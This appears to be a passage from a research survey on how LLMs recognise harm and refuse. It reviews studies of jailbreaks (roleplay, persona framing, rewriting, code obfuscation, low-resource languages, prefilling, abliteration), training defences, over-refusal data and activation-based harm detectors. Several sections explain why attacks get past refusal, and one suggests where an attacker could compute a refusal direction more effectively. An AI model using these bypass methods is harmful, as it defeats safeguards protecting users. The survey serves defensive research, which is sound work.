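Chua and colleagues measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B under persona framing, which asks the model to answer as a character without its usual rules, and under semantic rewriting and code obfuscation. The three attacks affected the model in different ways while it read the prompt:

- Persona framing left the harm signal active from layer 12 to layer 28 but suppressed refusal.
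- Semantic rewriting suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal direction active.
- Code obfuscation left both signals near zero, so the prompts looked much like harmless ones.

The rewritten requests scored lower for harm than harmless prompts did in nearly every layer. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewrites resemble educational or safety-conscious writing. Some rewrites may also ask for something milder than the original request, which would make a lower harm score partly correct.

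The refusal result for rewriting is harder to explain, because the model complied with these prompts even though its refusal direction was active. That direction therefore cannot have captured the whole decision. Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal has several directions, which would explain this result, but Chua and colleagues did not test that explanation by steering the model on the jailbreak prompts. They only measured how strongly each direction was present.

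They then repeated the measurements while the model was answering, using a new harm direction computed by comparing the first 32 tokens of harmful answers with those of harmless ones. This direction therefore measures whether the model is writing something harmful, regardless of how the user phrased the request. Under persona framing and rewriting, the harm signal became about as strong as in other harmful answers. Under code obfuscation it was only moderate, but still distinct from the signal in harmless answers.

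The refusal signal also returned under persona framing and rewriting, but the model kept answering. Chua and colleagues conclude that the signal came too late to stop the answer. If so, a late refusal signal may not be enough, which is a reason to consider a component that can interrupt the answer directly, though it would have to act quickly. Chua and colleagues plotted each kind of answer at the token where its signal peaked, so their main comparison shows how strong recognition gets but not how much harmful text the model has written by then.

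The pattern was less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B. Persona framing and rewriting left moderate to high harm and refusal signals in the prompt, and only code obfuscation had the same effect as in Llama. During the answer, Qwen's harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama. The refusal signal that returned in Qwen may therefore be largely the harm signal measured again.

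### Safety attention heads

Several studies look for the same split in individual attention heads. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* examines an attack that exploits a model's tendency to continue the text it is given. The researchers copied the output of one head at a time from a run where the attack worked into a run where the model refused, and noted which heads changed the result most. They then switched off the most influential heads, calling a head a safety head if this raised attack success and a continuation head if this lowered it.

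In Llama 2, the attack originally succeeded on 16% of AdvBench requests. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five reduced this to 4.4%, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

To find out what the safety heads do, the researchers used Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task, in which the model must answer affirmatively if a request is harmful. They varied the strength of the safety heads and counted how many harmful requests each model identified.

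| Strength of the safety heads | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 51.5% | 97.1% |
| Normal | 89.0% | 97.1% |
| Five times normal | 96.2% | 44.6% |

Llama 2 became much worse at identifying harm without its safety heads, so those heads seem to support recognition. Qwen2.5 identified harm equally well without its safety heads, but did worse when they were amplified. This makes sense if its heads promote refusal, since the task requires an affirmative answer and promoting refusal makes that answer less likely.

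This shows that safety heads can serve different functions in different models. It doesn't show that one model has separate heads for recognition and refusal, because the researchers did not find both kinds in the same model. Llama 2's heads could contribute to refusal directly as well as supporting recognition.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) distinguishes heads that lose their activity under attack from heads that stay active even after the attack succeeds. It finds that safety features in the middle layers remain substantially active when the model complies, which supports the premise that a model can recognise harm without refusing. *ASGuard* (2025) instead examines whether certain heads make a model vulnerable to particular jailbreaks.

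Refusal can also weaken without an attack. *When Thinking Backfires* reports that Qwen3-4B gave harmful responses to 22.9% of harmful requests when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 15.4% when it did not. A probe could easily separate harmful from harmless inputs in both modes. The signals for refusing and complying were separable when reasoning was off but overlapped within the chain of thought. This is some evidence that a model still recognises harm when reasoning makes it less likely to refuse. But the harmful and harmless inputs came from different datasets, so the probe may have used differences in topic or style.

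The same study found heads that attend to the empty space where the reasoning would normally go when reasoning is switched off. Removing these heads lowered the refusal signal more than removing random heads. They are safety attention heads in the broad sense, but their effect depends on the conversation's format as well as its content.

### How roleplay weakens the signal

Among attack families, roleplay has the most detailed evidence. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four roleplay prompts that surround a request with a persona, a scenario and instructions about the answer. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Across two collections of requests, the four models they tested refused 41% to 99.4% of the harmful requests without roleplay and 0% to 10.4% with it.

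Chowdhury and colleagues then measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests survived. Let $r$ be the difference-in-means between harmful requests and their harmless partners without roleplay, and let $\delta$ be the same difference with roleplay. The surviving share is

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along the original direction, and 0 means none of it is left along that direction. They calculated $\rho$ at the tokens of the request and at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, just before the model starts to answer. The results below are from the later layers of the three models that allowed a full comparison.

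| Effect of roleplay | At the request | At the start of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model stopped refusing | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| The model still refused | — | 0.26–0.30 |

The models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests while reading them, but this difference was much smaller by the point where the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation. They describe it only as a pattern across positions and do not claim to have found the mechanism, although the name suggests that roleplay weakens a connection.

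Because of how attention works, roleplay instructions that come after a request cannot affect the activations at the request itself. This explains part of the pattern and makes the high values there weaker evidence than they seem. The instructions can affect activations at the start of the answer, where the signal was clearly weaker when the model stopped refusing. Even when the model still refused, roleplay had removed about 70% of the difference.

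Restoring the missing part of the difference at the start of the answer made the models refuse again, in up to 100% of cases with the best settings. Chowdhury and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they computed and tested the correction on the same requests. In later tests on separate requests, shifting the activations toward their average without the roleplay scenario reduced harmful answers in all four models, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The correction was not specific to harm, which is a serious problem for any component that adds a general push toward refusal.

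Chowdhury and colleagues traced part of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B to individual components. When they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with those from a prompt without the scenario, the share of harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points. Replacing random heads had no comparable effect. The instructions about the answer worked through other components, including a feed-forward block in layer 10.

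The function of these heads is still unclear. Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it, but the effect also changed with the wording of the instructions. They also could not establish a path from the influential components to later ones. There is good evidence that roleplay changes refusal through particular heads, but not that it cuts a link between recognition heads and refusal heads.

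### Requests in other languages

Models also refuse fewer harmful requests in languages that are rare in their training data. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. The models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in ten widely used languages, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six low-resource languages, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource group, so the main problem was failing to refuse harmful ones.

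Aziz and colleagues computed a harm direction from the ten widely used languages and used it to separate harmful from harmless requests in the other languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of them, even where the models rarely refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so a threshold chosen for English would miss many of them.

The study's title is stronger than this evidence supports. Aziz and colleagues computed their direction at the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly refusal information, so the direction probably mixes harm with refusal. It may have picked up a refusal signal too weak to stop the model from answering. Aziz and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, where they claim only that a complete absence of harm information cannot explain many of the failures.

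Aziz and colleagues then tried to repair refusal. They trained a classifier on the activations and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. When the classifier labelled a request harmful, they added the harm direction. Otherwise, they removed it. The models refused 67.2% of harmful requests in these languages after this change. The table breaks down the requests the models still did not refuse. Its first and last columns are approximate values derived from the refusal rates for the six languages.

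| Model | Harmful requests still not refused | Share of these labelled harmful | As a share of all harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 67.8% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 50.3% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9% | 6.3% | Under 1% |

The middle column counts only failures that remained after the repair, and its labels come from the added classifier, so it does not measure how often the original models recognised harm and answered anyway. It does show where a stronger refusal component could help. In Qwen, for about a quarter of all harmful requests, the classifier labelled the request correctly but the added direction failed to produce a refusal. A stronger component might stop these answers. In Gemma, nearly all the remaining failures came from the classifier, so a stronger component would make almost no difference.

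Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tested Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and major Indian languages, in English and five Indian languages. In the middle of the network, the harm direction for English had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with those for the Indian languages, so recognition was shared across languages. But recognition was stronger in English, where the direction was considerably longer, which means that harmful and harmless requests were further apart.

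When the model refused, its activations changed along a direction almost perpendicular to the harm direction, mostly in the last layers. Kompella and Mahajan tested how the harm signal leads to a refusal by adding the harm direction at layer 10. When they added it for a single pass through the model, a refusal word became more likely in the next few layers, but the effect disappeared before the output. When they added it for every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size changed about 13% of the harmful cases.

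Kompella and Mahajan conclude that refusal builds up over successive tokens. This is plausible, but Sarvam-30B writes a chain of thought before its answer, so the next token would be unlikely to be a refusal word whatever the harm signal was. They did not test this conclusion in a second model, and whether to refuse may be settled much sooner in models that answer immediately.

They also found that changing individual attention heads produced almost no additional refusals, although many of these runs ended before the model had committed to an answer. Halving the output of the entire last attention block made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, so in this model that block mostly worked against refusal.

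### Which attacks a separate component could catch

The premise holds for some attack families but not others. A separate refusal component can act only if its gate detects harm, so the table shows when the gate would have a usable signal.

| Attack family | Harm signal in the prompt | When a gate could act |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | Usually intact | Before the answer |
| Templates, personas and roleplay | Often intact at the request | Before the answer, if the gate checks the request itself |
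| Low-resource languages | Present but weaker | Before the answer, with an adjusted threshold |
| Persuasion and semantic rewriting | Often suppressed | Sometimes only during the answer |
| Code obfuscation | Almost absent | During the answer, with a moderate signal |

The premise that a jailbroken model can still recognise harm without refusing is best supported for suffixes and reasonably well supported for personas and roleplay. For persuasion and rewriting, it holds only if recognising harm during the answer counts, and for code obfuscation even that signal is weak. The table omits long conversations because none of these comparisons measured both harm recognition and refusal in them.

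In roleplay jailbreaks, a gate could fail even though the model recognises the harm. A gate that reads only the last token before the answer would get a much weaker signal of harm than one that reads the request.

These results also come from attacks designed to overcome refusal, in models where no gate depended on the harm signal. An attacker had no reason to suppress that signal as long as the model complied. It survived suffix attacks, for example, but a search might still find suffixes that suppress both the harm signal and the refusal signal.

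## Refusal training that changes where and how the model declines

Chua and colleagues found that a jailbroken model's refusal signal can return during a harmful answer without stopping it. This may be partly because ordinary training includes almost no examples of refusals that begin partway through an answer. Several research groups have therefore trained models to refuse at other points in an answer, or with different wording, without changing the models' structure. Each model still has one set of weights and one output head.

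### Refusal position bias

In ordinary safety data, the response to a harmful request opens with "Sorry", "I cannot" or something similar. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* calls this refusal position bias and measures its effect on two of Meta's Llama 3 chat models, using 800 prompts from six attacks. If the models did not refuse immediately, they almost never refused at all. The 8-billion-parameter model produced a refusal word within its first five tokens 478 times and later only twice. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the counts were 441 and 2.

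Supervised fine-tuning computes its loss per token, so if every refusal begins with "Sorry", the model is trained to start refusing only directly after the request. It gets no examples of what to do after "Step 1: gather the following tools", so it continues the list, as it learned to do in pretraining.

An attacker can exploit this by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, prefilled harmful answers to 100 requests from AdvBench, and the attack succeeded more often as the prefilled text got longer. CodeAttack exploits the same weakness through the prompt alone. The attacker asks the model to complete a program, and the harmful request becomes visible only as the model fills in the code, so there is little to refuse at the first token, when the model would normally decline.

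### Decoupled Refusal Training

Decoupled Refusal Training tries to remove this bias by putting harmful answers into the training data. Each safety example has a harmful request $q$, a safe response $r$ and a harmful response $u$, and the loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log P_\theta(r \mid q, u_{<k}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{|u|} \log P_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid q, u_{<t})$$

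The first term cuts the harmful response at a random point $k$, places the part before the cut in front of the safe response, and trains the model to produce the safe response. The second, called Reinforced Transition Optimization, trains the model to produce the word "sorry" at every position in the harmful response. Neither term trains the model to write the harmful tokens, which serve only as context.

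Suppose the request is for help breaking into a house and the harmful response is "First insert the tension wrench", with one token per word. If the random cut keeps three tokens, the first term gives the model one transition to learn: after "First insert the", it should write a complete refusal. The second term gives it five:

| Harmful text after the request | Token to learn next |
|---|---|
| None | sorry |
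| First | sorry |
| First insert | sorry |
| First insert the | sorry |
| First insert the tension | sorry |

A 200-token harmful response would provide 200 of these targets. They add little computation because a transformer predicts the next token at every position in a single pass.

The method therefore decouples refusal from its position in the answer, but not from harm recognition or from the learning of other tasks.

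The researchers trained base versions of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and of two Mistral models on 60,000 ordinary instructions and 3,000 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses, and a copy of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to give harmful answers wrote the harmful ones. The table gives attack success rates for the 70-billion-parameter model, including versions trained with only one of the two terms. PAIR uses a second model to keep rewriting the prompt, AutoDAN evolves prompts by recombining them, and SelfCipher includes examples of harmful answers in its prompt. CompletingAttack removes the chat formatting so that the request reads like text to be continued.

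| Attack | Ordinary safety training | Harmful openings only | "Sorry" at every position only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 86.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| PAIR | 76.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
| Ready-made jailbreak prompts | 41.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| SelfCipher | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0% | 0% |
| CompletingAttack | 95.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AutoDAN | 74.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |

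On average, attack success fell from 70.6% to 8.8%, while scores on maths, general knowledge and everyday instructions barely changed. The method also helped Meta's own chat version of the model, which already had extensive safety training. CodeAttack's success rate on that version fell from 80.5% to 5.5%, though average helpfulness dropped by about two points. The larger Mistral model also improved, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. Its text reports a fall from 79.1% to 8.7%, while the individual results average 77.1% before training and 12.6% after.

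Training on harmful openings alone helped most against CompletingAttack, which also relies on the model's tendency to continue text, but did nothing against CodeAttack or PAIR. Training on "sorry" at every position improved resistance to those two attacks. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same safe and harmful responses did not improve resistance to CodeAttack, so the benefit depended on how the loss used the harmful responses, not just on having them in the data.

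A model that stops halfway through an answer may already have given dangerous information. The researchers checked for this with a stricter measure, which counted an attack as successful if the model gave any harmful step. The model almost always refused before giving one.

The drawback was more over-refusal, which rose on XSTest from 18.8% with ordinary safety training to 64%. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data brought it down to 18% but raised average attack success to 13.2%. The researchers measured that 18% on the remaining prompts from the same small benchmark, so this model had been trained on prompts similar to the test questions, while the model with ordinary safety training had not.

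### Adding unlearning

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, offer an explanation for DPO's weakness at teaching refusal. (They are a different group from Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who compared the harm and refusal directions.) DPO rewards the gap between the safe and the harmful response, and its updates shrink as this gap grows. Let $c_s$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of the safe response, and $c_u$ the same factor for the harmful one. The updates then have a weight proportional to

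$$w = \frac{c_u^{\beta}}{c_s^{\beta} + c_u^{\beta}}$$

At the start both factors are 1 and $w$ is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the study, $w$ falls to $1/(10+1)$, or about 0.09, if the refusal becomes 100 times more likely and the probability of the harmful response does not change. If the harmful response becomes 100 times less likely and the probability of the refusal does not change, $w$ falls to $0.1/(1+0.1)$, also about 0.09. Training has nearly stopped in both cases, although in the second the model is no more likely to refuse than before. It may have moved to a third response that the training data never covered.

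Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR) splits the two goals, so that success at one doesn't slow down the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(r \mid q, u_{<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(u \mid q)}{P_{\text{ref}}(u \mid q)}\right)\right]$$

The first term is the same training on harmful openings that Decoupled Refusal Training uses. The second makes the harmful response less likely than it was in the frozen reference copy. Zhao, Cai and colleagues call this unlearning harmful knowledge, although a lower probability for particular answers does not show that the model has lost the knowledge behind them. A weighted version of the method gives more weight to words such as "cannot". Each token's weight depends on how strongly a DPO-trained model favours it compared with the original model.

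They tested the method on Llama 3 8B and a smaller Gemma 2 model. These are the attack success rates for Llama:

| Training | Prefilling | Suffix search | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Harmful openings, no unlearning | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| Weighted DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

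Nearly all the protection against prefilling came from the harmful openings. Unlearning lowered the success rates of the suffix and AutoDAN attacks by another four or five percentage points, which is useful but modest. Multi-turn attacks succeeded almost as often as before in Llama. The weighted version did better in Gemma, where it reduced their success rate from 55.4% to 34.7%. All of the refusal training used single-turn examples, which probably limited its effect.

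The same tests included a publicly released Llama 3 model trained to disrupt its own internal activations on harmful text. This model was much weaker against prefilling (33.8%) but beat both versions of DOOR on the other three attacks (4.5%, 0% and 21.3%). This shows that resistance to prefilling is a poor guide to resistance in general, although Zhao, Cai and colleagues treat it as reliable. The comparison cannot show which method is better, because the model's developers used different training data.

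The method did not reduce over-refusal either. The refusal rate on XSTest was 40.9% for the original Llama model, 40.7% with DOOR and 44% with the weighted version. Zhao, Cai and colleagues suggest that some of the randomly cut openings contain nothing harmful, so the model learns to refuse after harmless words. This would be a bigger problem for Decoupled Refusal Training, which attaches "sorry" to every opening, however short.

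### Training with the refusal direction removed

A harmful opening simulates one kind of jailbreak in the text. DeepRefusal, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, also simulates jailbreaks inside the model. They observed that jailbreak prompts weaken the activations along the refusal direction, so they erased this direction during training and required the model to refuse anyway. The procedure has four steps:

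1. Compute a single refusal direction from the original model and keep it fixed.
2. In each training batch, select each layer with probability $p$, and each token position within a selected layer with probability $p$.
3. Erase the refusal direction from the activations at the selected places.
4. Train the model to refuse harmful requests in this state, sometimes after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

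With two random switches added to the usual erasure formula, the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ becomes

$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} - Q_\ell M_{\ell,t}\,(\hat{r} \cdot h_{\ell,t})\,\hat{r}$$

where $Q_\ell$ and $M_{\ell,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At $p = 0.5$, the setting that worked best, any one activation has a one-in-four chance of losing the direction.

Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with each ingredient alone and with both, so their results show what each contributes. In the "direction erased" attack, the attacker computes a refusal direction from the newly trained model and removes it.

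| Training | Prefilling | Direction erased | CodeAttack | Suffix search | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 82.7% | 83.5% | 58.8% | 62% | 39.5% |
| Harmful openings only | 3.0% | 77.7% | 46.7% | 50% | 20.0% |
| Direction removal only | 83.7% | 0% | 5.2% | 50% | — |
| Both | 0% | 3.3% | 0% | 2% | 28.5% |

Each ingredient protected the model against the attack it imitates and did almost nothing against the attack the other imitates. Direction removal also protected against CodeAttack, which it does not resemble on the surface. The success rate of suffix attacks fell to a low level only when the training combined both ingredients. All four models learned from the same requests, so these results are better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison.

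Training that combined harmful openings with erasing the direction produced less over-refusal than ordinary refusal training, but more than harmful openings alone. The model refused more harmless requests as training erased the direction more often, up to 49.5% at $p = 1$. These figures depend on 500 borderline examples that Xie and colleagues added to the training data to prevent over-refusal.

The method worked less well in other models. In Mistral 7B, CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% after ordinary refusal training. In Llama 2 7B, erasing the original refusal direction no longer produced any harmful answers, but erasing a newly computed one produced them for 36.9% of requests. The training had apparently moved some of the refusal behaviour to a new direction, which an attacker could also find. Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality,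 also fell from 6.89 to 5.94.

It is unclear whether a model without its refusal direction learns to refuse directly from harm recognition. Xie and colleagues used a difference-in-means direction, which may include some of the harm signal. Attack success rates also cannot show what the model relies on in place of that direction.

### Separating the apology from the reason

All these methods keep the usual apology and change the conditions under which the model learns it. *Refuse without Refusal* tests whether the apology itself causes problems. The researchers used a larger model to rewrite each of 256 responses to harmful requests as a short statement of non-compliance followed by a reason. They trained copies of the same base models on the statements, the reasons or both, adding the same 1,024 ordinary instructions each time.

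A model trained only on reasons still declines. When asked how to blow up a house, it responded that this is illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help, without using the phrase "I can't". A search for stock phrases would miss this kind of refusal, so the researchers used a language model as the judge and checked its ratings against human ratings. The table shows how many of XSTest's safe prompts each model answered and its average rate of compliance with harmful requests across four safety benchmarks, some of which include jailbreak prompts.

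| Training responses | Llama 3.1 8B: safe prompts answered | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful compliance | Mistral 7B: safe prompts answered | Mistral 7B: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 39% | 21% | 49% | 16% |
| Statement only | 48% | 25% | 56% | 27% |
| Reason only | 71% | 20% | 75% | 15% |

Dropping the statement greatly reduced over-refusal and left resistance to jailbreaks about the same. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose slightly. On one of the two collections, it went from 2% to 6% in Llama and from 0% to 6% in Mistral. Reasons that named the requested action worked better than generic ones. They raised the share of safe prompts answered to 80% in Llama and 83% in Mistral, but again slightly increased compliance with harmful requests.

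The wording of the refusal statement mattered less than its regularity. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason for refusing, Llama answered only 44% of the safe prompts, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. When they used 15 different refusal statements instead of one, it answered 55%. Moving the usual statement from the beginning of the response to the end raised the figure from 39% to 60%. A fixed opening probably lets the first token determine the whole response, based on whatever cue the model learns fastest.

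Often that cue is an alarming word. The researchers examined which word in each of 79 safe XSTest prompts most influenced Llama's response. The most influential word was a risky-sounding one in 48 prompts for the model trained on statements and reasons, and in none for the model trained on reasons alone. They also tried to create this association deliberately by adding the refusal statement only to training examples that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the other four versions stayed at 88% or above. For "kill", the share fell only from 82% to 76%, a difference of three questions out of 50.

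Giving only reasons also reduced over-refusal without any fine-tuning. The prompt for the base Llama model contained a few example conversations, including two responses to harmful requests. When those two responses gave only reasons, the model answered 81% of the safe prompts, compared with 52% when they also included refusal statements.

### Refusal triggers

Models trained only on reasons still failed to answer at least a quarter of the safe prompts, so stock phrases cannot fully explain over-refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing remedies explain little about why a model refuses harmless requests when its safety examples were all labeled correctly.

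Training on one prompt also changes the response to similar prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measures this influence during safety training and finds that it is particularly strong between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look like them. Correctly labelled harmful requests can therefore teach the model to refuse similar harmless ones. The paper also reports that even ordinary prompts had a refusal probability of about 10% during the early and middle phases of training.

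Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, look for the features that the neighbours share. They define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training request once the harmful part is removed. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents becomes a request for ways to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. The office, the cabinet and the phrase "explain the steps" were in the original request that the model learned to refuse.

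One experiment fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had previously been removed, using harmful requests with refusals and generic harmless requests with answers. The training raised the model's refusal rate on harmless trigger requests from 3.6% to 71.4%. Rewriting the triggers to be less like the original harmful requests lowered the rate to 45.4%. The model had learned to refuse in response to harmless features of the harmful requests as well as the harm itself.

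Their remedy is to train the model to answer the triggers. They compared 248 harmless examples made from the triggers with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset:

| Harmless training data | Ordinary requests refused | Maths problems refused | Borderline requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| 22,000 generic examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
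| 248 matched examples | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The matched examples did far better with far less data, with some loss of safety. But the result for generic data is suspiciously bad. The model refused 96% of school maths problems, so something went wrong in training, and ordinary safety training left maths scores intact in the experiments on Decoupled Refusal Training. Every refusal rate in these results is also above the original level, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below it.

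A second experiment gives a fairer comparison, using reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. Generic data caused no refusals of maths problems. Matched data still reduced refusals on one set of harmless requests from 67% to 18%, but the share of harmful requests not refused on another benchmark rose from 0.3% to 9.7%. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords, so the shares of harmful requests not refused are not true attack success rates.

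### Longer refusals that are harder to erase

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) added to the training response in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, whereas *Refuse without Refusal* removes part of it. They suspected that abliteration, which removes the refusal direction from a model's weights, works because short, uniform refusals concentrate the behaviour in one direction. Their extended refusals combine a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. They fine-tuned three chat models on 4,289 of these responses and 5,711 ordinary instructions, then attacked each model by erasing its refusal direction. For each attack, they chose the direction whose removal stopped the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of responses coherent.

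| Model | Original: refusals before and after erasure | Extended refusals: before and after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The original models lost 78 to 80 percentage points after erasure, while the retrained models lost at most 9.1. Erasure also damaged the retrained models' other abilities more. The retrained Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 46.4 to 41.8, compared with a fall from 47.5 to 46.8 for the original. An attacker gains less from unlocking a model if doing so also damages it.

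The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the longer format, because the retrained models also had thousands of additional refusal examples. A better control would be a model trained on short refusals of the same requests. DeepRefusal's experiments provide a rough substitute, in which ordinary refusal training lowered the success rate of direction removal only from 92.5% to 83.5% in Llama 3 and from 90.4% to 73.3% in Llama 2. Additional short refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although the data and models differed.

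The proposed mechanism is less certain. Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that longer refusals spread the safety signal across many dimensions, and point out that erasure reduces the distance between harmful and harmless prompts less in the retrained models than in the originals. But in Llama 2, the retrained model kept refusing after erasure with a distance of 61 between the two groups, while the original stopped refusing with a larger distance of 83.

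A simpler possibility is that the attack computes its direction in the wrong place. It uses the tokens of the prompt, just before an ordinary model would apologise, but a model trained on extended refusals starts with a neutral overview and declines a paragraph later. An attacker might do better by computing the direction where the explicit refusal begins.

### Better data or separation

The gains against prefilling come mainly from better data. In the DOOR and DeepRefusal experiments, training on harmful openings with an otherwise ordinary loss provided nearly all of the protection. Adding matched harmless requests to the training data also reduces over-refusal. Neither improvement requires any part of the model to handle refusal separately.

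Harmful openings, however, barely affected resistance to CodeAttack. It improved when training taught refusal at every position or removed the usual refusal direction. Teaching refusal at every position separates refusal from the start of an answer, but it does so within shared weights. Removing the refusal direction during training makes refusal depend less on any one part of the model. Extended refusals have the same aim, which is hard to reconcile with proposals to collect refusal in one component.

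Separating the statement from the reason comes closest to showing that separation itself helps, because the researchers kept the requests and most of the wording fixed. It reduced unnecessary refusals, with no clear gain against jailbreaks. But the experiment with "Thank you for asking!" suggests that the main problem was a repetitive opening.

These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, mostly with fewer than ten billion parameters, so the gains may differ in size on current systems. They still raise the standard for a separate refusal component. Comparing it with a single model trained on harmful openings and matched harmless requests would be more informative than comparing it with a model trained on stock apologies, which is fairly easy to beat.

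## Detectors that read harmfulness from the model's own activations

A separate refusal component needs a signal that switches it on. This signal usually comes from a guard model, a second language model that labels each request safe or unsafe. Reading the chat model's own activations would take much less compute, because the model already produces them, and it might catch requests whose wording causes a guard model to mislabel them. The third premise, that a separate component can turn recognition into refusal without harming ordinary tasks, holds only if these readings are accurate enough, however well the refusal component itself works.

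### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm score from their jailbreak experiments into a detector called Latent Guard. Setting it up takes 100 harmful and 100 harmless example requests and no training. The examples supply a harmful and a harmless average for each layer $\ell$, taken at the last token of the request, and a new prompt with activations $h_\ell$ gets the score

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[\cos(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}})\Big]$$

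where $L$ is the number of layers and the two $\mu_\ell$ are the averages. Latent Guard labels the prompt harmful if the score is above zero.

Suppose a model had three layers and two numbers per activation, with a harmful average of $(3, 4)$ and a harmless average of $(4, 3)$ at every layer. A new prompt might score as follows:

| Layer | Activation | Cosine with harmful average | Cosine with harmless average | Difference |
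|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 3 | (−3, 4) | 0.28 | 0.00 | +0.28 |

The mean difference is about 0.09, so Latent Guard labels the prompt harmful, although the first layer alone would have given the opposite answer.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta. For each chat model, they tested both detectors on prompts that the model had handled wrongly, so the prompts differ between columns. Each cell gives the share that Latent Guard labelled correctly, then the share for Llama Guard 3.

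| Prompts the chat model got wrong | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix jailbreaks | 100% / 100% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100% / 97.8% |
| Template jailbreaks | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Persuasion jailbreaks | 41.6% / 0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Harmful requests answered without a jailbreak | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 100% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |

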